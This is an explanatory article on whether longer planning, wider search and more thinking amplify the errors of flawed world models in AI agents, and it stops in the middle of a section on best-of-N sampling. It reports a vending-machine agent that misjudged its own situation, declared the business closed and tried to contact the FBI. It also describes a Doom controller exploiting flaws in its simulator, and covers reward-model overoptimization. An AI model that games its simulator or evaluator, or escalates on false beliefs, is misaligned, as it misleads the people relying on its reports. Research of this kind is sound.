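# Does stronger reasoning amplify errors from flawed world models in AI agents?

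## What are a world model, stronger reasoning and amplified error?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, repeatedly reading information about its surroundings and acting on it. Most agents now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a database or an ordering system. To choose between actions, an agent needs some way to predict the result of each one. Researchers call whatever supplies those predictions the agent's world model.

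World models leave things out and get things wrong. Developers keep improving the reasoning that uses these models, so that agents plan further ahead, weigh more options and think longer before they act. Better reasoning might make a wrong model do more harm, just as a driver who follows a wrong map for three hours ends up further off course than one who gives up after ten minutes. But it might also help agents catch the model's errors, since a careful driver is more likely to notice that the streets don't match the map.

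### The agent loop

As an invented example, suppose an agent orders stock for a small shop. The *state* of the shop is everything that affects what happens next, including the units on the shelf, orders in transit, the money in the bank and tomorrow's weather. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as order 100 units or wait. The *dynamics* are the rules for how one state turns into the next, including changes that nobody reports to the agent, such as a lorry breaking down. The agent sees only the shelf count and its email and has to infer the rest, which is called *partial observability*.

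Zhu (2026) writes this loop in symbols in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. At step t, the environment is in state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which depends on the state but may reveal only part of it, and takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁ with probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the loop repeats. Because the agent may never see sₜ itself, it acts on its history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of its observations and actions so far. A *policy* π is a rule that turns a history and a task into an action. This setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

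The agent does not have the true dynamics, T. It has an estimate, T̂ ("T-hat"), in the notation of *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018). Every policy π therefore has two values. V(π, T) is the total reward π earns on average in the real environment, which for the shop is its profit. V(π, T̂) is what π would earn on average if the world model were right. The agent can calculate only V(π, T̂), so if it takes its model at face value, it picks the policy with the highest V(π, T̂). The danger is that this policy exploits the model's mistakes, which Arumugam and colleagues call planner overfitting.

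### Explicit and implicit world models

In some agents, the world model is a separate component. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) split an agent into a large network that learned to model the environment and a small controller that learned to act with its help. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the idea to software. It is a language model that reads the interaction so far and the agent's next action, then writes out what the environment would return, such as a web page, a phone screen or a tool's response. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could choose at every step between trying an action in a simulator and carrying it out for real.

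An engineer can measure an explicit model's error directly by giving it an action and comparing the predicted result with the actual one. This comparison doesn't measure whether the model helps the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, treats accuracy and usefulness as separate questions.

Many language agents have no such component. Text from the internet describes a great many actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to predict the text may also pick up some ability to predict consequences, as Zhu argues, but nobody put a world model at a known place inside it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose to speak of a world model only where some simple function can read the state of the world off the network's internal activity. They do not accept good performance as proof, since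 a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table. For agents a looser sense is more useful: the world model is whatever the agent uses, explicit or implicit, to predict how its environment will respond. (A theorem on competent agents, which bears on whether they repair their models, implies that they must contain one.)

Inferring an implicit world model from behaviour can be misleading. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan. They then reconstructed the street map that the generated routes implied. It had streets with physically impossible orientations and needed flyovers across other streets, so the team concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann,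 Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the most accurate of these networks and found a faithful map. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy.

The same bad routes could have come from two quite different faults. The actual fault was that the network lost track of its position. When the taxi was deep into a ride and still far from its destination, the internal signal for its current intersection weakened, and the signal for another intersection could take over. The network then made a turn that was legal at that other intersection but impossible at the taxi's actual location. Beckmann and colleagues recovered much of the performance by strengthening the correct signal or suppressing the interference.

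### Four kinds of flaw

Suppose the shop's shelf is empty on Friday, and the agent had predicted a full one. Several flaws could lie behind that.

The agent may have had too little data. If its records hold only two deliveries, both quick, even an estimate that matches them will be too low. Theory handles this case well. When an agent estimates T̂ from n samples of each action in each state, Arumugam and colleagues can bound the difference between V(π, T̂) and V(π, T) with high probability. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times the data halves it.

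The model may instead lack a variable or a rule. For example, the supplier may not ship at weekends, but T̂ does not include the day of the week. More records of the same kind then only make the estimate of a misleading average more precise. In language agents, the omission can happen in the prompt. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) observes that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to write out. A fixed selection from that state can leave out the evidence on which the next state depends.

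Information also goes out of date. For example, a two-day delivery estimate can become wrong when a supplier moves its warehouse. Zhu's formal set-up excludes this by assuming that the dynamics stay fixed during an episode, but they may change while an agent runs a business for months.

The last possibility is that the agent is mistaken about the current situation. For example, it may record an order as delivered when the goods are still in transit. T̂ may be perfect here, but the agent's estimate of sₜ is wrong. The lost taxi is one example. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which language models operate a simulated vending machine, describes another. In a run that lasted only about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its orders had been delivered before they arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also had a rule wrong. It assumed that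 the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten consecutive days of failing to pay the daily fee. It announced that the business had closed, though it was still open, and tried to contact the FBI when the fee kept coming out of its account. The run contained both kinds of error, and the final balance alone would not have revealed either.

That test dates from February 2025, but related mistakes still occur. Shi, Li and colleagues' *AutoVend* (2026) describes a larger test with 20 machines and three-day deliveries. In one run, the current model Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit, and the simulator rejected all 49 requests. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total but had not checked that these included the products it was requesting.

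### Four things that go by the name of stronger reasoning

An agent with a longer planning horizon considers the consequences of an action further into the future. Theorists usually set the horizon through a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a planner looks about 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.9 and about 100 with γ = 0.99. *POMRL* (2022) defines the best horizon as the one that minimises planning loss, which is the reward an agent loses in the true environment by planning with an approximate model. A body of theory on horizons starts from planning loss.

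A wider search keeps the distance the same but compares more candidates. For example, it might compare three thousand order schedules for the month instead of three.

A language model thinks more at the time of use by generating more intermediate reasoning before it acts. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes sequential scaling, which lengthens a single chain of reasoning, from parallel scaling, which runs several chains side by side. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

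Training a model to reason changes its weights. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, and the trained model reasons at greater length. The change in weights can also alter the model's implicit world model, not only how it reasons.

A result about one of these need not hold for the others, and experiments disagree even about thinking time alone. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that prompting mid-sized models to keep thinking first raised their accuracy and then lowered it, while splitting the same budget across parallel chains and taking a majority vote brought consistent gains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the reverse on long tasks that a model must execute turn by turn, where voting helped a little and sequential thinking helped a lot. On factual questions, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective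 for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that parallel sampling reduced invented answers mainly because the models declined to answer more often. All three papers tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the levels may have changed. Their disagreement is a reason to check which kind of reasoning the experimenters varied whenever a study finds that "reasoning" helps or hurts.

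### Amplification and how to test for it

Amplification means that the same model error does more damage as reasoning gets stronger. Let πₖ be the policy that an agent picks with an amount k of reasoning, where k might count steps planned ahead, options compared or words of thought. The damage can grow in two ways as k increases. In *falling performance*, the agent's real results, V(πₖ, T), get worse. In a *growing overestimate*, the gap between its predicted and real results, V(πₖ, T̂) − V(πₖ, T), widens.

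An agent's results can improve while its forecasts become less accurate. For example, an agent might expect 100 and get 90, then, with more reasoning, expect 130 and get 95. Its result is 5 higher, but its forecast error has grown from 10 to 35. Whether that matters depends on who relies on the forecast. A manager who approves the plan because the agent forecast 130 is worse informed than one who relied on the earlier forecast of 100.

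To show amplification, an experimenter has to hold the flaw fixed, vary only the reasoning, and measure results in the true environment. The experimenter also needs a control run with a correct world model, because if more reasoning lowers performance there too, the flaw is not the cause. The experimenter must also record the agent's prediction before it acts, because results alone cannot show whether the agent overestimated the outcome.

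Comparisons between different models fail this test because they change the world model and the reasoning at once. Shi and colleagues ran five current models, each at its highest reasoning setting, for 180 simulated days. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about 309,000 yuan on average and Kimi K3 with about 92,000. A fixed inventory rule made 211,000, ahead of four of the five models. The models differ from the rule, and from one another, in how they estimate demand as well as in how they plan, so these results don't show that elaborate reasoning lost to a simple rule.

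*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a small case study of one game. Agents that worked directly on the game's state won about 79% of the time, while language models that read only text won 11%. The agents that used the game's state had also trained on that game, so the results don't isolate the effect of access to the state.

### The late deliveries

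With invented numbers, the shop can show both forms of amplification at once. It sells 10 units a day at a profit of $1 each, and storing a unit overnight costs one cent. The supplier sells only in batches of 100, and the 30-day month opens with 100 units on the shelf. In the agent's world model, an order placed in the morning arrives before opening two days later, but in reality it takes five days. The agent does not revise this belief during the month, so the flaw stays fixed.

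With little reasoning, the agent follows a reorder rule and buys a batch when the shelf is down to 40 units (two days' sales plus 20 spare) and no order is outstanding. The 40 units last four days, so the shelf is empty for one day before each delivery. This happens twice in the month, so the shop sells 280 units instead of the 300 the agent expected.

With more reasoning, the agent plans the whole month at once. To save on storage, it times each batch to arrive on the morning after the last unit sells, so it orders on days 9 and 19. If deliveries took two days, no schedule could do better. But the batches arrive on days 14 and 24, so the shelf is empty for three days and the shop sells 270 units.

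| | Reorder rule | Month-long plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit the agent expects | $280.50 | $286.50 |
| Profit the shop makes | $266.60 | $256.80 |
| Overestimate | $13.90 | $29.70 |

The three-day error is the same, but expected profit rises, real profit falls, and the overestimate more than doubles. With the correct delivery time, the same planner would order on days 6 and 16 and earn the full $286.50, so planning a month ahead is not a problem in itself.

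The result depends on the rule that the plan replaces. Without the 20 spare units, the rule reorders at 20 and the shop sells only 240 units in the month, 30 fewer than under the plan. The stronger reasoner now does better, even though the flaw and the plan are the same. The spare stock had protected the first rule, and the longer plan treated that stock as waste.

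## When does planning further ahead on a wrong model make decisions worse?

The month-long plan hurt the shop because one delivery time was wrong by three days. Much smaller errors can also spoil a long plan. The planner uses the world model to predict tomorrow's state from today's, then predicts the day after from that prediction, so an early mistake affects every later step.

### How small errors add up

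Suppose each predicted step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. Every step is then right in 82% of ten-step predictions and 36% of fifty-step predictions. Real errors are rarely independent, though, and many do no harm. A model that always confuses two identical shelves is never entirely right, but an agent that uses it can still order the right stock. The possible gap between a policy's predicted value, V(π, T̂), and its real value, V(π, T), matters more than the chance that every step is right.

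Theorists have a standard bound on this gap, known as the simulation lemma. Let e be the largest error the model makes about a single step, measured in total variation, which is the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any event at that step. With e = 0.01, no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point. Let Rmax be the largest reward available in one step, and suppose that the agent knows the rewards and that none is negative. Then, for every policy,

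|V(π, T̂) − V(π, T)| ≤ γ · e · Rmax / (1 − γ)²

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves a lemma from which the bound follows. No future can be worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ), the discounted total for an agent that collects Rmax at every step. If the model wrongly moves a probability of e from the worst future to the best, its estimate rises by at most γ · e · Rmax/(1 − γ), with the extra γ because that future starts one step later. The model can make this mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted mistakes multiplies the total by another 1/(1 − γ). The horizon therefore enters the bound twice, because an agent that looks further ahead has more steps at which to be wrong and each mistake can change its estimate by more.

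With e = 0.01, the bound is 9% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9 and 99% at γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but simple situations can come fairly close to it. For example, suppose a machine earns $1 a day and has a 1% chance each day of breaking for good, but the world model contains no breakdowns. At γ = 0.9, the machine is worth $10 under the model and $9.17 in reality. At γ = 0.99, it is worth $100 under the model and $50.25 in reality.

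An overestimate like this doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If every machine on sale breaks down equally often, the agent overvalues them all and still buys the best one. Its choice gets worse only when the errors change how the options rank. Jiang and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most twice the largest error in value, because the agent can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks by at most that error each. A longer horizon therefore raises the limit on the loss, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent's decisions worse.

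### Why a longer horizon can overfit

Jiang and colleagues asked whether an agent should sometimes plan over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it. The *evaluation discount factor*, γeval, is part of the task and determines how much later rewards count in the final score. The *guidance discount factor*, γ, is a setting of the planner. The agent estimates T̂ from n samples of each action in each state, finds the best policy under T̂ and γ, and follows it in the real environment. They measure the planning loss with γeval, in the starting state where it is largest.

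If T̂ were correct, the only reason to choose γ below γeval would be to save computation. For an estimated T̂, their main theorem gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

planning loss ≤ Rmax · (γeval − γ) / ((1 − γeval)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible dynamics when planning with γ. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which disappears when γ equals γeval. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls as the agent gathers data.

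The bound can be rewritten as Rmax · (H − h + 2ch²), where h = 1/(1 − γ) is the planner's horizon, H = 1/(1 − γeval) is the task's horizon, and c is the square root in the original second term. Each extra step of planning lowers H − h by one but raises 2ch² by a growing amount. If c is treated as fixed, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4c). Since c shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, quadrupling the data doubles the best horizon, until it reaches H.

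Jiang and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting because the number of policies a planner can end up with, |Π|, grows with γ. A planner with γ = 0 chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. It doesn't use T̂, so errors in T̂ can't affect its choice, and (ties aside) it can end up with only one policy. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible dynamics, and none drops out. None drops out because a policy that is optimal for a short-sighted planner in one world is also optimal for a longer-sighted planner in a slowed-down copy of that world, where the state often stays the same for a step. With 10 states and 2 actions, the count eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 conceivable policies. A model built from few samples contains chance patterns, and a planner with more policies available is more likely to find one that exploits them.

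To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and set γeval to 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. For each problem they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. They estimated a model from each data set by counting what followed each action, then planned with eleven values of γ. In the problem they plot as typical, the loss falls as the planner looks further ahead, then rises. The best horizon grew longer with more data, both on average and in almost all individual problems. Even with the most data, though, the average best γ was no higher than about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps.

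A related test shows both forms of amplification. As γ increased, the chosen policy's value in the estimated model kept rising, but its real value rose and then fell. Beyond the best horizon, performance therefore fell while the overestimate grew. This counts as amplification because only γ changed while each estimated model stayed the same, and because planning with γeval is optimal by definition when the model is correct.

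The theorem is useful for predicting how the best planning horizon changes, but its numerical guarantee is of little use on problems this small. With δ = 0.05 and the largest data sets, which have about 25 samples of each action in each state, the bound never drops much below 100, the largest possible loss. The measured losses in the typical problem were about 5 or less.

It also covers only errors from too little data, not errors from a missing variable such as the day of the week. Jiang and colleagues credit earlier work by Petrik and Scherrer with showing that a short horizon can also help when the model is inaccurate because of approximations. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in RockSample, a partially observable benchmark, where the planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate planning depth scored best with 5,000, 20,000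 and 100,000 samples, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

Prior knowledge from related tasks can also lengthen the best planning horizon, without more data on the task itself. *POMRL* considers an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The paper reproduces the U-shaped curves and then blends the true average dynamics of the whole family of tasks into each estimate. Giving this prior knowledge more weight reduced the loss and lengthened the best horizon, though the number of samples from each task was the same.

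### When deeper search makes a game program play worse

In the 1980s, researchers found that searching more moves ahead could lead to worse decisions in games, a phenomenon called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) traces the discovery to Beal, Nau and Pearl, who studied artificial games in which players split a board. The programs used minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them.

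A game program knows the rules, so its dynamics are exact, but it can only estimate scores for the positions where its search stops. At each level, minimax takes the highest or lowest score, which tends to select scores with large errors. (The same effect arises when an agent compares many plans.) A deeper search repeats this selection more often, but it usually still improves decisions because positions nearer the end of a game are easier to judge. In the board-splitting games, however, the final outcomes were independent of one another, so neighbouring positions could have unrelated values.

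A later analysis by Nau and colleagues, summarised by Nguyen and Ramanujan, identified three conditions that make the pathology more likely: many possible moves per turn, little similarity in value between nearby positions, and scores that take only a few distinct values. Chess has many moves per turn, but nearby positions tend to be similar in value. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead a move later. In artificial games where a position's value built up along the path to it, this similarity was enough to remove the pathology from minimax. Chess programs also use finely graded scores, and deeper search was an important reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. However, Nau and colleagues did find the pathology in some parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah.

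Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in Monte-Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. It explores one line of play at a time. At each position, it adds each move's average result so far to a bonus for rarely tried moves, then picks the move with the highest total. A constant sets the size of the bonus. When the search reaches a new position, it scores that position and averages the score into every position along the way.

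One study used games in which every position is a certain win or loss, with an adjustable "critical rate" that sets how often a wrong move throws away a win. For each combination of settings, it generated 500 games and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations. When the critical rate was 1, so that every position with a choice had just one good move, longer searches led to worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and a large bonus for exploration. At 0.5, it almost vanished.

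The theorem guarantees the pathology at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is extremely large, at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched. For 1,000 positions this is about 8,500, while results range only from −1 to +1. The exploration bonus then far outweighs the results, so the search spreads evenly over all moves. Deep in the tree, good and bad branches contain nearly the same share of wins, and averaging hides the difference between them. In the experiments, the pathology also appeared at much smaller constants.

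The theorem holds even if the program's scores are perfect. In that case, the model has no error for the search to amplify, and the failure comes entirely from how the search explores and averages. Without the control run, an experimenter could easily mistake this failure for amplification.

The experiments also complicate the standard account of chess. Using a strong engine to judge positions, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled. In their artificial games, searching deeper with minimax made decisions worse once the critical rate reached about 0.7. This happened even with finely graded scores, so the effect doesn't require coarse ones. They leave open whether Monte-Carlo tree search ever shows the effect in a real application.

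### A horizon test with learned world models

*HaM-World* (2026) tests the planning horizon with a neural network that learned the dynamics of simulated machines, whereas the games had exact rules and Jiang and colleagues' models were small tables of probabilities. Its system, also named HaM-World, controls the machines by planning inside the learned model. At every step, the planner draws 128 possible action sequences, scores them with the model, and concentrates on the best 16. After six rounds of this, it carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

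The system normally plans 6 steps ahead. After training, the experimenters kept its weights fixed and changed only the number of planning steps. In the table, the return is the total reward in an episode, and the prediction error is the squared distance between the internal state the model predicts and the one it computes from the real observation.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Prediction error at 3 steps | Prediction error at 20 steps |
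|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing up a pole) | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | 0.77 | 7.30 |
| Cheetah (run) | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | 1.21 | 9.45 |
| Finger (spin an object) | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | 0.72 | 11.55 |
| Reacher (reach a target) | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | 1.28 | 14.05 |

The best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the return was 9% below its usual level on Cheetah, 16% below on Reacher and 86% below on Finger. The return fell most on the two tasks with the largest prediction errors at 20 steps, which is consistent with accumulated errors causing the drop.

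Four tasks are too few to establish that pattern, and all four used the same planner and the same kind of model. The results at 6 steps are averages over three training runs, but there is no measure of spread for the other horizons. Finger's collapse is far too large to be noise, but Cartpole's gain at 20 steps is smaller than the normal variation between its runs.

Part of the harm may also come from the planner searching longer plans less thoroughly. A 20-step plan contains more than three times as many actions as a 6-step plan, but the number of candidate plans did not grow to match. Running the planner with the true simulator instead of the learned model would separate the two causes, but the experiment does not include such a run. The experiment therefore shows that looking further ahead can badly hurt a planner that uses a learned model, but not how much of the harm comes from errors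 in the model.

Accuracy over a few steps was a poor guide to accuracy over many. HaM-World had a lower prediction error than a rival system, TD-MPC2, on all four tasks at 3 steps, but a higher error on all four at 20 steps. On Finger, its error grew sixteenfold, while TD-MPC2's rose only from 3.48 to 3.90. Each system's error is measured in its own internal coordinates, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the difference in growth is clear. A developer who compares world models only on short predictions could pick the one that is worse for long plans.

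*HaM-World* also reports a direct test of how prediction errors affect choices. Both systems ranked the same 64 candidate plans in each of 600 situations. HaM-World ranked the best plan first in 33% of them and TD-MPC2 in 15%. Larger errors in predicted reward went with worse choices, but the correlation was only 0.47, so error size accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how far the chosen plans fell short of the best ones. One would expect this if errors do harm only when they change the order of the plans.

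### Replanning and adjusting the horizon

An agent that replans after every step stops errors in one prediction from carrying over into the next, but it can still choose the wrong current action because of a mistaken prediction about what will happen 20 steps later. *HaM-World* makes the usual argument that, with replanning, the controller never needs an accurate prediction that far ahead, because each real observation replaces the predicted state. In the Finger experiment, however, the system replanned at every step and still lost 86% of its return. The experiment has no run without replanning, so how much worse the system would have done without it is unknown.

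Replanning also helps only if the agent observes the error early enough to avoid the harm. A shop agent that checks the shelf every morning will see that a delivery is late, but by then it has already lost the sales. If it still assumes that delivery takes two days, it will order too late again.

Another response is to plan only as far ahead as the model's accuracy justifies. Jiang and colleagues tried choosing γ by cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the policy in a model built from the third. No single γ was best at every data size, but this procedure came close to the best fixed γ at each size. They warn that a model built from a small validation set can give a biased estimate of a policy's value. Cross-validation also checks one part of the data against another, so it can't reveal an error that all the data share,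 such as a delivery time that changed after the agent stopped recording.

A single horizon may still be wrong for most of the environment. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let it vary from state to state. Their agent runs its world model forward for several steps to estimate how good a state is, and learns its policy from those estimates. The horizon therefore affects what the agent learns rather than how it plans each action. They prove that the error in an H-step estimate is at most

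K · Σ γᵗ⁺¹ · E[W(sₜ)], summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

where W(sₜ) is the distance between the predicted and real next state at the state reached after t steps, and K measures how sharply the estimated values change between similar states. The simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere in the environment. This bound counts only errors in states that the agent's policy would actually reach, so a model can be badly wrong in one place and safe to use elsewhere.

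The agent learns these accumulated errors by comparing predicted next states with the real ones it experiences, and gives less weight to estimates over horizons where the error is large. Xiao and colleagues tested this in a four-room maze with a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. An agent with a fixed five-step horizon failed to learn a stable policy. The adaptive agent stopped using the model in the bad room, kept using it in the others, and learned faster than an agent with no model. With a perfect model, the fixed and adaptive agents did equally well and both beat the agent with no model, so the fixed agent's earlier failure was caused by the flaw in the model rather than the five-step horizon.

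The adaptive method also helped when the agent used a model trained in an open space to navigate rooms and mazes with walls. It helped less when the agent had to learn its model during the task, because the model kept changing and the agent's estimates of the model's errors lagged behind. In that setting, the basic version of the method did no better than its competitors. It beat them only after Xiao and colleagues trained the model on just the half of each batch of data with the smallest estimated errors. Among the fixed horizons they tried in this setting (1, 3 and 5 steps), a single step worked best in every environment.

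## Does comparing more options favour the ones the model gets wrong?

An agent that compares more plans can keep each prediction as short as before, but the plan with the highest predicted value is likely to be one whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose the shop agent must choose between three suppliers that would all earn the shop the same profit. Its forecast for each supplier is off by a random amount but right on average. The agent picks the supplier with the highest forecast, and because the true profits are equal, that is the one with the most favourable error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the best one should expect disappointment on average. This holds even if no single estimate is biased, because choosing the highest estimate creates the bias.

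With three equally good options and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. With thirty, it is about 2. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value, because a clearly better option tends to be chosen whatever its error. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the disappointment falls to 0.54 and the chooser picks the right option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. A mistake in their original simulation had understated the disappointment, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 at one standard deviation.

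### More options, better results and worse forecasts

In most decisions, the options differ in value and the agent's predictions carry some information about which is best. Let V be an option's true value and X the model's error, so the prediction is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the option with the highest prediction out of 10 has an average predicted value of √2 × 1.54 ≈ 2.18.

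To find out how much of this is real, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both means are zero, it reduces to

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Here the two variances are equal, so an option's true value is on average half its predicted value. Among 10 options, the one with the highest prediction has an average predicted value of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. Among 1,000, these averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Comparing 1,000 options instead of 10 therefore roughly doubles both the true value of the chosen option and the overestimate.

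As the agent compares more options, it also falls further short of what it could achieve with a perfect model. With a perfect model, the best of 10 options would deliver 1.54 and the best of 1,000 would deliver 3.24, so the shortfall grows from 0.45 to 0.95. But real performance never falls in this example, however many options the agent compares. The same is true with larger errors. If their standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, only a tenth of each prediction would be real, but the agent would still gain a little from every extra option.

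### When the real result gets worse

Now suppose a model predicts the value of 99% of options exactly. The other 1% are unlike anything in its data, and it predicts a value of 10 for each when the actual value is 0.

| Options compared | Normal errors: predicted | Normal errors: delivered | Rare large errors: predicted | Rare large errors: delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
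| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

With 10 options, usually none is unfamiliar, and the agent does better than it would with normal errors. With 1,000, at least one is almost certainly unfamiliar, and the agent picks it. Yet both models have a mean squared error of 1, so an engineer who tested them on randomly chosen options would rate them as equally accurate.

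Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether choosing the options with the highest predicted value keeps working depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. (Goodhart's law says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two heavy-tailed variables is enormous, it is usually because one of them is enormous. Likewise, if errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, an enormous prediction usually consists of an ordinary true value and an enormous error.

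Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that accepts only options whose predicted value is above some threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and true values have sufficiently lighter tails, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value eventually returns to the average of all options, which is what the agent would get by choosing at random. If the errors have very light tails, as normal errors do, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

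Both theorems hold in the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, not at the thresholds an agent would use. They also assume that errors are independent of true values, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only options of middling value have errors, and those errors have light tails and average zero at every true value. The highest predictions then come almost entirely from middling options, so a strict enough threshold brings the average value of the selected options back to middling, even though the errors have light tails.

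The rare errors in the table have a similar effect. They never exceed 10, so their tails are not heavy, but the overrated options are never good. If the true values of these options varied as much as those of other options, an agent with 1,000 options could choose among about ten overrated ones and would get a true value of about 1.5.

### An agent that exploited its simulator

Errors in unfamiliar situations are especially dangerous for learned world models, because a planner can steer towards those situations. The model's own errors can also lead to unfamiliar situations. Talvitie (2017) showed this in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a simple shooting game, in which a model produced scenes unlike any in its training data.

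The classic demonstration is in *World Models*. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of an agent acting at random in a scenario from the video game *Doom*, where monsters throw fireballs from across a room. They trained a neural network on these recordings to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely inside this learned simulator and tested it in the real game. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

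In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some episodes. In other episodes, it made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the controller reached states far from the training data, where the simulator was wrong. They also note that the controller could read the simulator's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

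They responded by making the simulator more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely it samples from the futures it considers possible.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | not applicable | 210 |

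At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived for almost the full minute in the simulator but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, it scored better in the real game than in the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that extra randomness makes tricks harder to find, but too much makes the simulator too hard to learn from, which is why the real score drops at 1.30.

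The table doesn't isolate the effect of selection, though. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the player did, so the controller could score well in the simulator without finding a trick or learning to dodge. The experiment also varied the simulator while keeping the training method the same, so it shows how large an overestimate can become, but not whether a stronger search would have increased it.

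### Measurements on language models

Experiments on language models come closer to such a test. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. A faulty scorer is only analogous to a faulty world model, because it judges answers and doesn't predict how an environment will respond to actions. But the selection works the same way, and an experimenter can raise N without changing the scorer. A separate control run isn't necessary, because with a perfect scorer, choosing from more answers can't make the result worse on average.

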